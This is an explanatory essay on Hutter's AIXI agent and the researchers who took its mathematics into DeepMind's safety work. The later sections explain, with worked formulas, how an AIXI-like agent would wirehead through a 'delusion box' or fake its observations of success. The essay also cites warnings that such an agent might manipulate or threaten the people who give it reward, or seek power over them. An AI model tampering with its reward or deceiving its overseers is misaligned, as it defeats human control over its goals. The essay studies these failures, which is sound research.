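# From AIXI to DeepMind's formal safety research: Hutter, Legg, Orseau, Ring and Everitt

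## What is AIXI, and what does it assume about agents and rewards?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, which learns about an unknown world by acting in it and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and developed it fully in a 2005 book. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers study it because it lets them state questions about very capable agents precisely enough to prove answers. Between 2005 and 2017, Hutter and people close to his work used it to show how such an agent can go wrong by taking over its own reward signal, rewriting its own code, or failing to recognize that it is part of the world. Several of these people later worked at the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. AIXI's assumptions largely determine how much of the theory carried over into DeepMind's safety research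 and how far it applies to systems that engineers train.

### The loop of actions and percepts

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action, and in this theory an agent is just its policy. The environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

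*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates how actions, observations and rewards fit together with a "Two Coins Game". A player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is either nothing or a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count may eventually notice and change the guess.

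The rules of the loop don't specify what the agent is rewarded for. The agent always seeks more reward, but its goal in a broader sense depends on whoever decides when reward arrives, much as an animal trainer can use treats to teach many different tricks. A utility function is more general because it assigns a value to a whole history, and reward maximisation is the special case in which that value is the sum of the rewards in the percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to these more general utility functions, partly because AI alignment may need a utility function that users can specify. The extension requires deciding how to value interrupted histories, because some programs stop producing percepts.

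The horizon is the number of cycles over which the agent adds up reward. Hutter illustrates its importance with chess, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. An agent that looked only at the next reward would play very badly, and it would still play badly if the rewards also reflected the pieces on the board. Discounting is an alternative to a fixed horizon, and it reduces rewards more the further away they are. Legg and Hutter calculate that at a discount factor of 0.95 per cycle, a reward of 0.7 that is ten cycles away counts as about 0.42, and the agent hardly plans beyond 20 cycles. In 2003 Hutter thought the horizon was the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI, but he had to revise that view twelve years later.

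### From programs to a decision

An agent that knew its environment could find the best way to act by calculation alone, searching through every option. AIXI does not know its environment, so Hutter replaces the true one with a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could produce.

The weights come from the universal prior, which is defined using a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This is called the reference machine. Every program that reads actions and prints percepts is a hypothesis about the world, and a program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Ray Solomonoff devised this rule in 1964 for predicting sequences. It is a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation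 that fits. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence-test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Complicated programs get less weight under the universal prior, but never zero, so the agent can still learn that the world is complicated.

Solomonoff also proved that if a computable source generates the data, the rule's total expected squared prediction error over an infinite future stays below a finite bound. The bound grows with the length of the shortest program for that source.

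The agent then performs a Bayesian update. It eliminates every program that, given the actions taken, would not have printed the percepts the agent received. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University that Hutter co-supervised, visualizes this process with a scaled-down Bayesian agent in a maze of ten by ten tiles. One tile dispenses reward, and the agent has one hypothesis for each place where that tile might be. As the agent moves through the maze, it assigns less probability to the tiles it has visited and more to those it has not.

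The last ingredient is planning, which alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over the percepts that might follow it. Put together, the action of AIXI in cycle *k*, with a horizon that ends at cycle *m*, is

$$
a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1} r_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\;\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}
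$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *U* for the reference machine and *q* for a program.

It is easiest to start from the right. The final sum collects every program *q* that, run on the reference machine with the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>, prints exactly the percepts in question, and adds up the weights of those programs. The first *k* − 1 of these percepts have already happened, so any program that conflicts with the history is missing from the sum. Prior and update therefore both sit in this one term. The square bracket is the total reward from the present cycle to the horizon. Each large Σ to its left averages over the percepts that could arrive in one cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for the situation those percepts would create. The order matters: the choice of *a*<sub>k+1</sub> stands inside the sum over the percepts of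 cycle *k* because the agent will have seen those percepts by the time it has to choose. The "arg max" at the front returns the action itself. AIXI performs it, receives a real percept, adds it to the history and does the whole calculation again. (A full Bayesian formula would divide by the total weight of the surviving programs. Hutter leaves the division out because it affects all actions equally.)

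### A worked example

Suppose that only two programs remain, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to 1. There are two actions. *Left* gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle under both programs. *Right* gives a reward of 0.2 under the 3-bit program and 1 under the 5-bit program.

With one cycle remaining, *left* has an expected reward of 0.5 and *right* has 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, so AIXI goes left. With more cycles remaining, the comparison changes because trying *right* once reveals which program is correct. If *right* gives a reward of 0.2, the agent can switch to *left* for the other cycles, and if it gives 1, the agent can keep choosing *right*.

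| Cycles left | Expected total if the agent starts with *left* | Expected total if it starts with *right* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.56 |

The last figure is 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1). With three cycles, the agent tries *right*, although the more probable program predicts a lower reward for it than for *left*. If the reward is 1, the 3-bit program is ruled out because it predicted 0.2, and the weight of the 5-bit program rises from 0.2 to 1. The expected reward per cycle is then 1 for *right* and 0.5 for *left*, so the agent keeps going right until the end.

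AIXI explores only when it expects the information to lead to enough extra reward within the horizon to offset the reward it loses by exploring. It does this without an added bonus for curiosity.

### The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, then Hutter's student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter himself turned the same ingredients into a definition of intelligence. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, the score of a policy π is

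$$
\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}
$$

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. *V* is π's expected total reward in μ, and *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg and Hutter keep the totals finite by including only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Later authors discount future rewards instead.

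The environments must be weighted unequally, since no one can spread equal weights over infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter accept that weighting by simplicity can favour a player who does worse in a particular environment. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out banknotes and hands one over each time the player says "yes", until the thirteenth round, when "yes" gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern and happens to say "no" survives. The measure still gives a higher score to the player who learned the pattern, because it is based on how well choices work on average over simple environments.

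AIXI gets the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure because of how the two are defined. The measure's weighted sum over environments equals the reward that a policy π can expect in the weighted mixture of those environments, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this expected reward. The score therefore gives anyone who doubts that the measure captures intelligence no independent reason to think AIXI intelligent. One outside critique, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical test difficult to build.

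### In what sense AIXI is optimal

No agent can do best in every environment, which Hutter proved with a simple example of two worlds. In one, taking action 0 first leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) and taking action 1 first leads to hell (reward 0 forever). In the other, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in will get reward 0 forever in one of them, whichever action it takes first. AIXI is therefore optimal in a weaker sense, which is that no policy has a higher expected reward when environments are averaged using the universal prior. In 2003 Hutter hoped for a stronger result, and presented "universally optimal" as a claim for which he had strong arguments but no full proof. He did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

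Both results became much less significant in 2015. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) first showed that Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy has it. For any policy and any challenger, some computable environment leads both to the first history at which they choose differently, then gives the policy reward 1 forever and the challenger reward 0 forever. The challenger does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well as the policy in every environment.

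Leike and Hutter's second result is that AIXI's behavior can depend heavily on the reference machine, which runs the programs and so determines how long they are. For prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters, because changing it adds at most a constant to the number of errors. Hutter had assumed in 2003 that its effect on AIXI was similarly slight. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment about as much weight as everything else together, or far more. AIXI therefore starts out convinced that deviating will end all reward. It can't discover that this is wrong while it follows the policy, because this environment and the ordinary mixture predict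 the same percepts until it deviates.

The size of the effect depends on a parameter ε, which can be arbitrarily small. On a scale where permanent full reward is worth 1, AIXI values any deviation at no more than ε/(1 + ε), so it follows the prescribed policy whenever it expects that policy to earn more than ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI will keep following a policy that earns 2% of the maximum. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect dogmatic. Because of such priors, AIXI defined with one universal Turing machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Legg-Hutter measure defined with another, and for some machines, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

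A poor choice of universal machine harms an agent much more than a predictor, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the consequences of what it did. If the agent never tries an action, a false belief about that action can last forever. Extra exploration solves this problem in a limited sense. Tor Lattimore, who wrote his thesis at the Australian National University, designed an agent that explores in bursts and whose average performance approaches the best achievable in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. But it must take exploratory actions that it has good reason to regard as extremely harmful or dangerous.

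Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in these proofs are contrived, but nobody has a satisfactory criterion for a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines by how briefly each can simulate the others, and found that no such ranking exists. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine. A safety claim about what AIXI would do therefore needs either a proof that covers every reference machine or an explicit assumption about the one in use.

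### AIXI's standing today

AIXI still serves as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include Hutter and Legg, treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence that runs through human-level and then superintelligent systems. Because AIXI is a learning procedure, the comparable system is a neural network architecture together with its training method. A trained language model would have to be compared with an AIXI that had seen the same training data, and a specialised system might well outperform AIXI on a narrow set of tests.

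Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps, but it still needs computing time of the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. Even at 100 bits, less than a short sentence of ordinary text, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build a modern engine, and they grant that AIXI theory is not the main force behind current AI. They do see a possible link, because training a large model to predict text resembles a resource-limited version of Solomonoff's method, but they say the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive. Since they include the theory's founders, this caution deserves as much notice as the link.

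### Three assumptions

The safety research that began with AIXI mostly accepts the mathematics and attacks what the set-up takes for granted.

Hutter models the agent and its environment as separate Turing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a private work tape, and he describes these work tapes as "mutually inaccessible". Later writers call such an agent dualist, after the philosophical doctrine that mind and matter are distinct. (Hutter does write of an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that the two interact.) AIXI considers only computable worlds and is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. An embedded agent, whose own computation is part of its environment, needs a different definition.

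AIXI also assumes that nothing can alter the agent's code or memory. The agent always calculates from a complete and correct history, which no action in the equation can damage. The chain of "max" operators assumes that the same maximiser, with the same goal, will choose in every cycle from *k* + 1 to the horizon. A physical machine has no such guarantee, because people, accidents or the machine itself can change the hardware that holds its memory.

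Another assumption is that the reward reflects what the designer intended. Hutter gave the environment control over reward because he expected humans to supply it, so that they could "dictate what is good and what is wrong". But the equation includes the reward only as a number *r* in each percept, without reference to humans or their intentions. One program may output a high reward because the agent has done its task, and another because something has set the reward channel to its maximum. If both fit the history, AIXI weights them by length alone and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter consider it arguable that maximizing reward would lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give. The most direct way to increase the total is wireheading, in which the agent takes control of the reward signal instead of doing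 the task.

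## Who belonged to Hutter's school, and how did they come to DeepMind?

The researchers who went on to question these assumptions had different ties to Hutter. He supervised Shane Legg, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt as doctoral students. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who were never his students, took up his mathematics independently, and Orseau later wrote papers with him. "Hutter's school" is therefore a loose name for people who worked with the same equations. All of them except Ring are known to have worked at DeepMind. Legg co-founded it, and Hutter joined nine years later.

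### Hutter and Legg in Lugano

Hutter trained as a physicist, with a doctorate from LMU in Munich, and has worked on the theory of induction and reinforcement learning since 2000. He began at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano, Switzerland. On *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*, he writes that he hired Legg as a PhD student and Jan Poland as a postdoctoral researcher in 2003 to investigate AIXI.

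While working as a software engineer, Legg read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, according to a 2023 profile in TIME.

The University of Lugano (USI) accepted Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), on 17 June 2008. Legg had done almost all of the research at IDSIA, but by then Hutter was a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. USI's notice of the defence, also titled *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists Hutter as research advisor and Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA as co-advisor.

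Legg's preface explains who contributed what. He and Hutter worked closely on one chapter, which grew out of Hutter's unpublished, handwritten derivations about temporal difference learning, a method that improves an estimate of future reward by comparing it with the estimate made one step later. The standard method needs a learning rate that someone has to tune by hand. Legg checked Hutter's proofs, picked the most promising equation, which calculates the rate for each step, and turned it into a working algorithm. In simulated random walks over 21 and 51 states, the algorithm outperformed the standard method with the best settings he could find.

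Another chapter, entirely Legg's own work, is about whether anyone could scale AIXI down into a practical program. The results were discouraging. No program can predict every computable sequence. One that could predict every sequence up to a moderate level of complexity would have to be very complex, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem would limit what mathematicians could prove about such programs. Legg concluded that practical systems should aim at sequences that can be produced with limited computing resources, but he did not know how best to describe that class. He already thought, then, that building a real machine from AIXI would require ideas missing from the theory.

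### What Legg wrote about the danger

In his closing chapter, Legg asks whether building superintelligent machines is a good idea. He argues that the consequences would be so great that even a small chance of success in the foreseeable future is reason enough to prepare. He does not claim that anyone will succeed, but most of the chapter tries to show that the chance is not negligible.

Partly on physical evidence, Legg concluded that the brain is very unlikely to be the most powerful intelligence possible. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could draw 10 megawatts. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and he calculated that the wires on a microchip carry them about four million times faster. He was less sure how anyone would build a more powerful intelligence. He considered scaled-down versions of AIXI, simulations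 of the brain, and artificial evolution, for which he proposed using the universal intelligence measure to decide which agents survive. He could not say how likely any of these was to work, but he thought it was not obvious that they would all fail.

Legg discusses danger in just a few pages. He starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself, and machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Legg reasons that humans dominate other species through intelligence, so a machine far more intelligent than humans would be enormously powerful and could do great good or great harm. He also points out that people debated moral principles such as racial equality for centuries, so if they waited until intelligent machines seemed close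 before thinking about the ethics, they would not have enough time.

This argument does not depend on AIXI. Legg does not prove that a reward maximiser would seize its reward signal, or ask what it might do to the people who supply the reward. He does mention that Nick Hay, a doctoral candidate associated with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was looking at whether AIXI theory could help researchers study the safety of intelligent machines. The institute, a non-profit, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Legg hoped that his introduction to AIXI would encourage more people to apply the theory to safety, and Orseau and Ring published results of that kind three years later.

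### From the thesis to DeepMind

After finishing his doctorate, Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London, according to a speaker's biography on The Lecture List.

Legg continued to speak about risk in public. On 31 October 2009 he gave a talk in London to about 50 people. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide, the "Halloween Scenario", on which Legg drew two conclusions from three assumptions about the early 2020s.

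Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute about what to do about the danger. In a blog post from before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote that, from the outside, the institute seemed to believe that only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design could be safe. He thought relying on one tightly constrained project would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress.

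In 2009 Legg met Demis Hassabis, another researcher at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Legg became chief scientist. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and its possible risks, to see how comfortable they were with ideas that many people found "completely bonkers".

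In 2011 he answered written questions about these risks for the online forum LessWrong. Assuming that no catastrophe interrupted progress, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely "badly done" AI was to cause human extinction, he said the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Because this range is so wide and assumes that the AI is badly done, it should not be read as a forecast that AI will probably kill everyone.

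Legg expected that the people who understood the machine would first take it beyond human level by scaling it up, and that it would probably improve itself after that. He could not say how fast this would happen, because even ideal algorithms might gain less and less from additional computing power. He also worried about what would happen if more people took the risk seriously, since by the time mainstream researchers were concerned, companies or governments might be secretly panicking and starting an arms race.

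Legg was one of the people who knew AIXI best, but a year after co-founding DeepMind he did not expect theory alone to make advanced AI safe. The interviewer asked him whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody agreed on what intelligence was or knew how a human-level system would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth considering, but that an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

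### Orseau, Ring and the AGI conferences

Orseau came to the subject in France. He completed his PhD in 2007 and became an associate professor at AgroParisTech in Paris the same year. Legg thanks Orseau and other colleagues in his 2008 thesis for discussions that helped his research, so the two were in contact by then.

Orseau explained what drew him to AIXI in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, titled *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He preferred simple, general designs with important proven properties, such as convergence of learning. He thought such proofs gave confidence that a system would work "for more than a few days ahead", and he could not see what would give the same confidence in more complicated designs that try to reproduce the structure of human thought. He admired Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself after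 proving that the change is an improvement, but he thought that its definition was not formal enough and that searching for the proofs would be extremely slow. He was looking for faults in AIXI, but he also regarded approximations of it as a plausible route to AGI.

Orseau's co-author on the early safety papers was Mark Ring, whose 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin was about agents that keep learning throughout their lives. Ring was at IDSIA when the papers appeared in 2011. Hutter had also worked there but had moved to Canberra several years earlier, so Ring's affiliation does not imply that Hutter supervised him or directed the work. In 2015 Ring co-founded Cogitai, a company that worked on continual learning.

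Orseau and Ring published two papers in 2011, one about agents that can deceive themselves by changing their own inputs and the other about agents that can modify themselves or die. The papers together won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. In 2012, Orseau and Ring turned to agents that are part of their environment, and the same conference series gave them the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea.

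These AGI conferences were the main place where the group could meet. Legg wrote in 2008 that most researchers were still very sceptical about seeing truly intelligent machines in their lifetimes, and that small conferences on AGI and on its safety had only recently appeared. He had helped to popularise the term AGI with his former boss Ben Goertzel, one of the organisers of the series. Hutter won a Kurzweil prize at the 2009 conference, and Orseau co-edited the proceedings in 2014. The prizes came from a small community that already took AGI seriously, so they are evidence of what its members valued but only weak evidence of opinion in the wider field.

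By 2013 Orseau was also writing with Hutter. With Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's doctoral students, they defined an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward. Orseau had moved to DeepMind by 2016, when he and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford published a paper on how to interrupt an agent without teaching it to resist.

### The Canberra students and their new colleagues

Leike and Everitt both earned their doctorates at ANU. Leike finished in 2016, a year after he and Hutter published results on bad universal priors. By 2017 he was at DeepMind, where he and several colleagues built small grid worlds to test whether learning agents behave safely. He then worked on training agents with rewards learned from human judgements. He moved to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024.

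Everitt worked on safety while still a student. In 2016 he and Hutter wrote a paper with others about agents that can change their own goals, and in 2017 they wrote about agents whose observed reward is corrupted. Everitt completed his thesis in 2018 and was at DeepMind by the end of that year.

Everitt and Hutter were in Canberra when they wrote the 2017 paper on corrupted reward with Victoria Krakovna, Orseau and Legg, who were at DeepMind. Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019, when Legg recruited him, so he worked on any earlier paper with its researchers as an outside collaborator. Hutter's former students and Orseau first brought AIXI's mathematics into DeepMind's safety work.

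In DeepMind's safety group, they worked alongside people from outside Hutter's school who had quite different training. Krakovna, who joined in 2016, had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Pedro Ortega, who also worked on the grid worlds, had studied at Cambridge, where he researched how agents should act when their computing resources are limited.

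| Person | Training | Main safety paper | At DeepMind | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | PhD in physics, LMU Munich | Agents that can change their own goals, with Everitt and others (2016) | Since 2019 | Senior Staff Researcher at DeepMind and honorary professor at ANU |
| Shane Legg | PhD, University of Lugano, 2008, under Hutter | Corrupted reward, with Everitt and others (2017) | Since 2010, as co-founder | Google DeepMind (2026), chief AGI scientist since 2023 |
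| Laurent Orseau | PhD in France, 2007 | Safe interruption, with Armstrong (2016) | By 2016 | Google DeepMind (2026) |
| Mark Ring | PhD, University of Texas at Austin, 1994 | Agents that deceive themselves, with Orseau (2011) | None known | Co-founder of Cogitai (2015) |
| Jan Leike | PhD, ANU, 2016, under Hutter | Grid worlds for testing safety, with Krakovna and others (2017) | By 2017, until he joined OpenAI | Anthropic (2024) |
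| Tom Everitt | PhD, ANU, thesis 2018, under Hutter | Corrupted reward, with Krakovna and others (2017) | By 2018 | Google DeepMind (2025) |

### Where they were in 2026

Legg has led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety since the early years, and he became chief AGI scientist in 2023, when the company merged with Google Brain. By then he was much more optimistic about a solution than his answers in 2011 had suggested. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. He thought later research had dealt with many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values.

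Hutter describes himself on his website (*HomePage of Marcus Hutter*) as a Senior Staff Researcher at DeepMind in London and an honorary professor at ANU. Some of his recent work is about trained neural networks, including a 2025 paper with Orseau and several colleagues on how prompts steer a trained model (listed in ML Anthology under *Hutter, Marcus*). The dblp bibliography also lists a 2025 paper by Hutter, Leike, Cole Wyeth and Jessica Taylor, so Hutter and Leike were still writing together years after Leike had left DeepMind.

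Hutter, Legg and Orseau all co-wrote the 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues. All three list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and Hutter also lists ANU. The author list shows where these older theorists work, but it is not a guide to who does safety research at the company, because Everitt and Krakovna are not on it. Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo, co-wrote the report while at Google DeepMind and has also written with Hutter about what goes wrong when a universal agent is part of its environment.

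## What does an AIXI-like agent do when it can alter its own inputs?

In 2011, Ring and Orseau argued mathematically that an AIXI-like agent will wirehead (alter its own inputs to get more reward) once it is sure enough that it can. They argued that agents that pursue a goal or try to make correct predictions, instead of maximizing reward, would also feed themselves false observations.

### Warnings before 2011

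In his 2005 book, Hutter warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who supply it. Nothing in AIXI's equation discourages this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had also argued on a mailing list that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Its users could then no longer train it with rewards to do what they wanted.

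Hutter warned about an agent that still needs people to issue its reward, while Yudkowsky warned about one that doesn't. Ring and Orseau added a model of how an agent could alter its own inputs, which let them calculate when it would do so.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau split AIXI's environment into an inner environment, where the agent is supposed to do its task, and a delusion box, which can change each observation before the agent receives it. The box stands for any mechanism that can do this, such as reward-issuing hardware that a robot can reprogram.

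The agent controls the box through its actions, each of which has two parts:

$$
a_t=\langle d_t,\;a^e_t\rangle ,\qquad o_t=d_t(o^e_t)
$$

The first part of the action, *d*, is a program that goes to the box, and the second, *a<sup>e</sup>*, is an ordinary move that goes to the inner environment. The inner environment responds to the move with an observation *o<sup>e</sup>*, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result, *o*. At the start the box passes observations through unchanged. The agent has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to the program, to emphasise how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings.

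This set-up needs no change to AIXI's mathematics. The inner environment and the box together form one computable environment, so AIXI already has a hypothesis that describes them.

Ring and Orseau introduce the delusion box with a more familiar problem. If a designer rewards a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore, the robot will soon discover that it can do both by turning in circles. A better reward rule could fix that, but no reward rule can stop an agent from using a delusion box, because the box changes the reward after the rule has produced it.

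### Four agents that share one equation

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give each future cycle.

| Agent | Utility | Weight of future cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the percept, between 0 and 1 | Equal up to a fixed horizon |
| Goal-seeking | 1 in the cycle in which its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each cycle of delay |
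| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each input it predicts correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal up to a fixed horizon |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the probability that its prior gives to the history | Only the cycle at the horizon counts |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the universal prior. The arguments about the box do not depend on that prior, so they apply to any agent that plans to maximize its reward, whatever it initially believes.

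### When the reward-seeking agent uses the box

The reward-seeking agent can program the delusion box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. It has to weigh this against the chance that there is no box. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward per cycle it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per cycle if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward per cycle is therefore at least P(DB). If it doesn't try, it gets *r* if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it doesn't, so it can expect at most P(DB) × *r* + 1 − P(DB). Trying the box is certainly better when the first figure exceeds the second:

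$$
P(DB) > P(DB)\,r + 1 - P(DB)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-r}
$$

| Expected reward without the box (*r*) | Probability above which the agent uses the box |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

The more reward an agent gets from its task, the more certain it must be that the box exists before using it. But the required probability stays below 1 unless the task gives the maximum reward in every cycle. So if the agent keeps finding evidence of the box, high task rewards below that maximum can delay the switch to the box but not prevent it.

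The agent may well start using the box earlier, because the calculation assumes the worst about using it and the best about leaving it alone. Suppose that the agent would also receive a reward of *r* per cycle in a world without a box, and that a failed attempt to use the box would yield no reward. The agent would then use the box once P(DB) exceeded *r*. If *r* were 0.6, it would need to be more than 60% sure that the box existed, instead of 71%.

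The term wireheading comes from experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. When a rat pressed a bar, current flowed through a wire to the reward centre of its brain, and rats neglected eating to press it. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, considers the delusion box a precise analogy to wireheading for agents that have a reward signal. Hibbard (2013) acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the analogy cannot be as close for agents without one, but he thinks the box is a natural way to extend the idea.

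Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's behavior to drug use. Unlike an addict in a stupor, however, the agent can still reason and learn about the world, because it has to falsify only the reward and can leave the rest of the observation alone. It can therefore notice anything that might cut off its supply of reward, so it should not be assumed harmless. If the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the agent may behave exactly like one that only tries to survive.

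### Goals and predictions

The goal-seeking agent has no reward to falsify, but it uses only its observations to judge whether it has reached its goal. For example, a robot whose goal is to see a tidy room would count a false image of one as success.

The more time the box would save, the less evidence the agent needs before it uses the box to fake the result. Suppose the agent needs ten actions to reach its goal honestly, but the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal takes three steps. Each cycle of delay halves the value of success, so honest work is worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>. Programming the box to show the three observations is worth at least P(DB) × 2<sup>−3</sup>. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P(DB) exceeds 2<sup>3−10</sup>, or 1/128. If the honest route took only four actions, this threshold would be 1/2.

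The prediction-seeking agent can make its inputs perfectly predictable by programming the box to show the same thing forever. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will learn that the box exists before it learns how the rest of the world works. A good predictor makes roughly −log<sub>2</sub> *w* errors before it settles on a hypothesis of prior weight *w*, because each error eliminates at least half the remaining weight. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, while all environments with a box have a combined weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>. The agent would then need about 100 errors to identify its world, but only about 20 to become confident that its world contains a box. It could then stop making errors by using the box to block out the world.

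Unlike the reward-seeking agent, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can benefit from the box only by replacing their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Its utility is higher when its observations were less probable under its prior, because few hypotheses predict improbable observations.

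The box does not help the agent, as a small example shows. Suppose the agent has four equally probable hypotheses. All of them include a delusion box, but each predicts a different sequence of red or green for the next two lights in the inner environment. If the agent programs the box to show red twice, all four hypotheses predict exactly what it will see, so it eliminates none of them. If it watches the real lights, the first eliminates two hypotheses and the second leaves only one. The agent wants to lower the probability of its history, and watching the real lights reduces it to a quarter of what it was.

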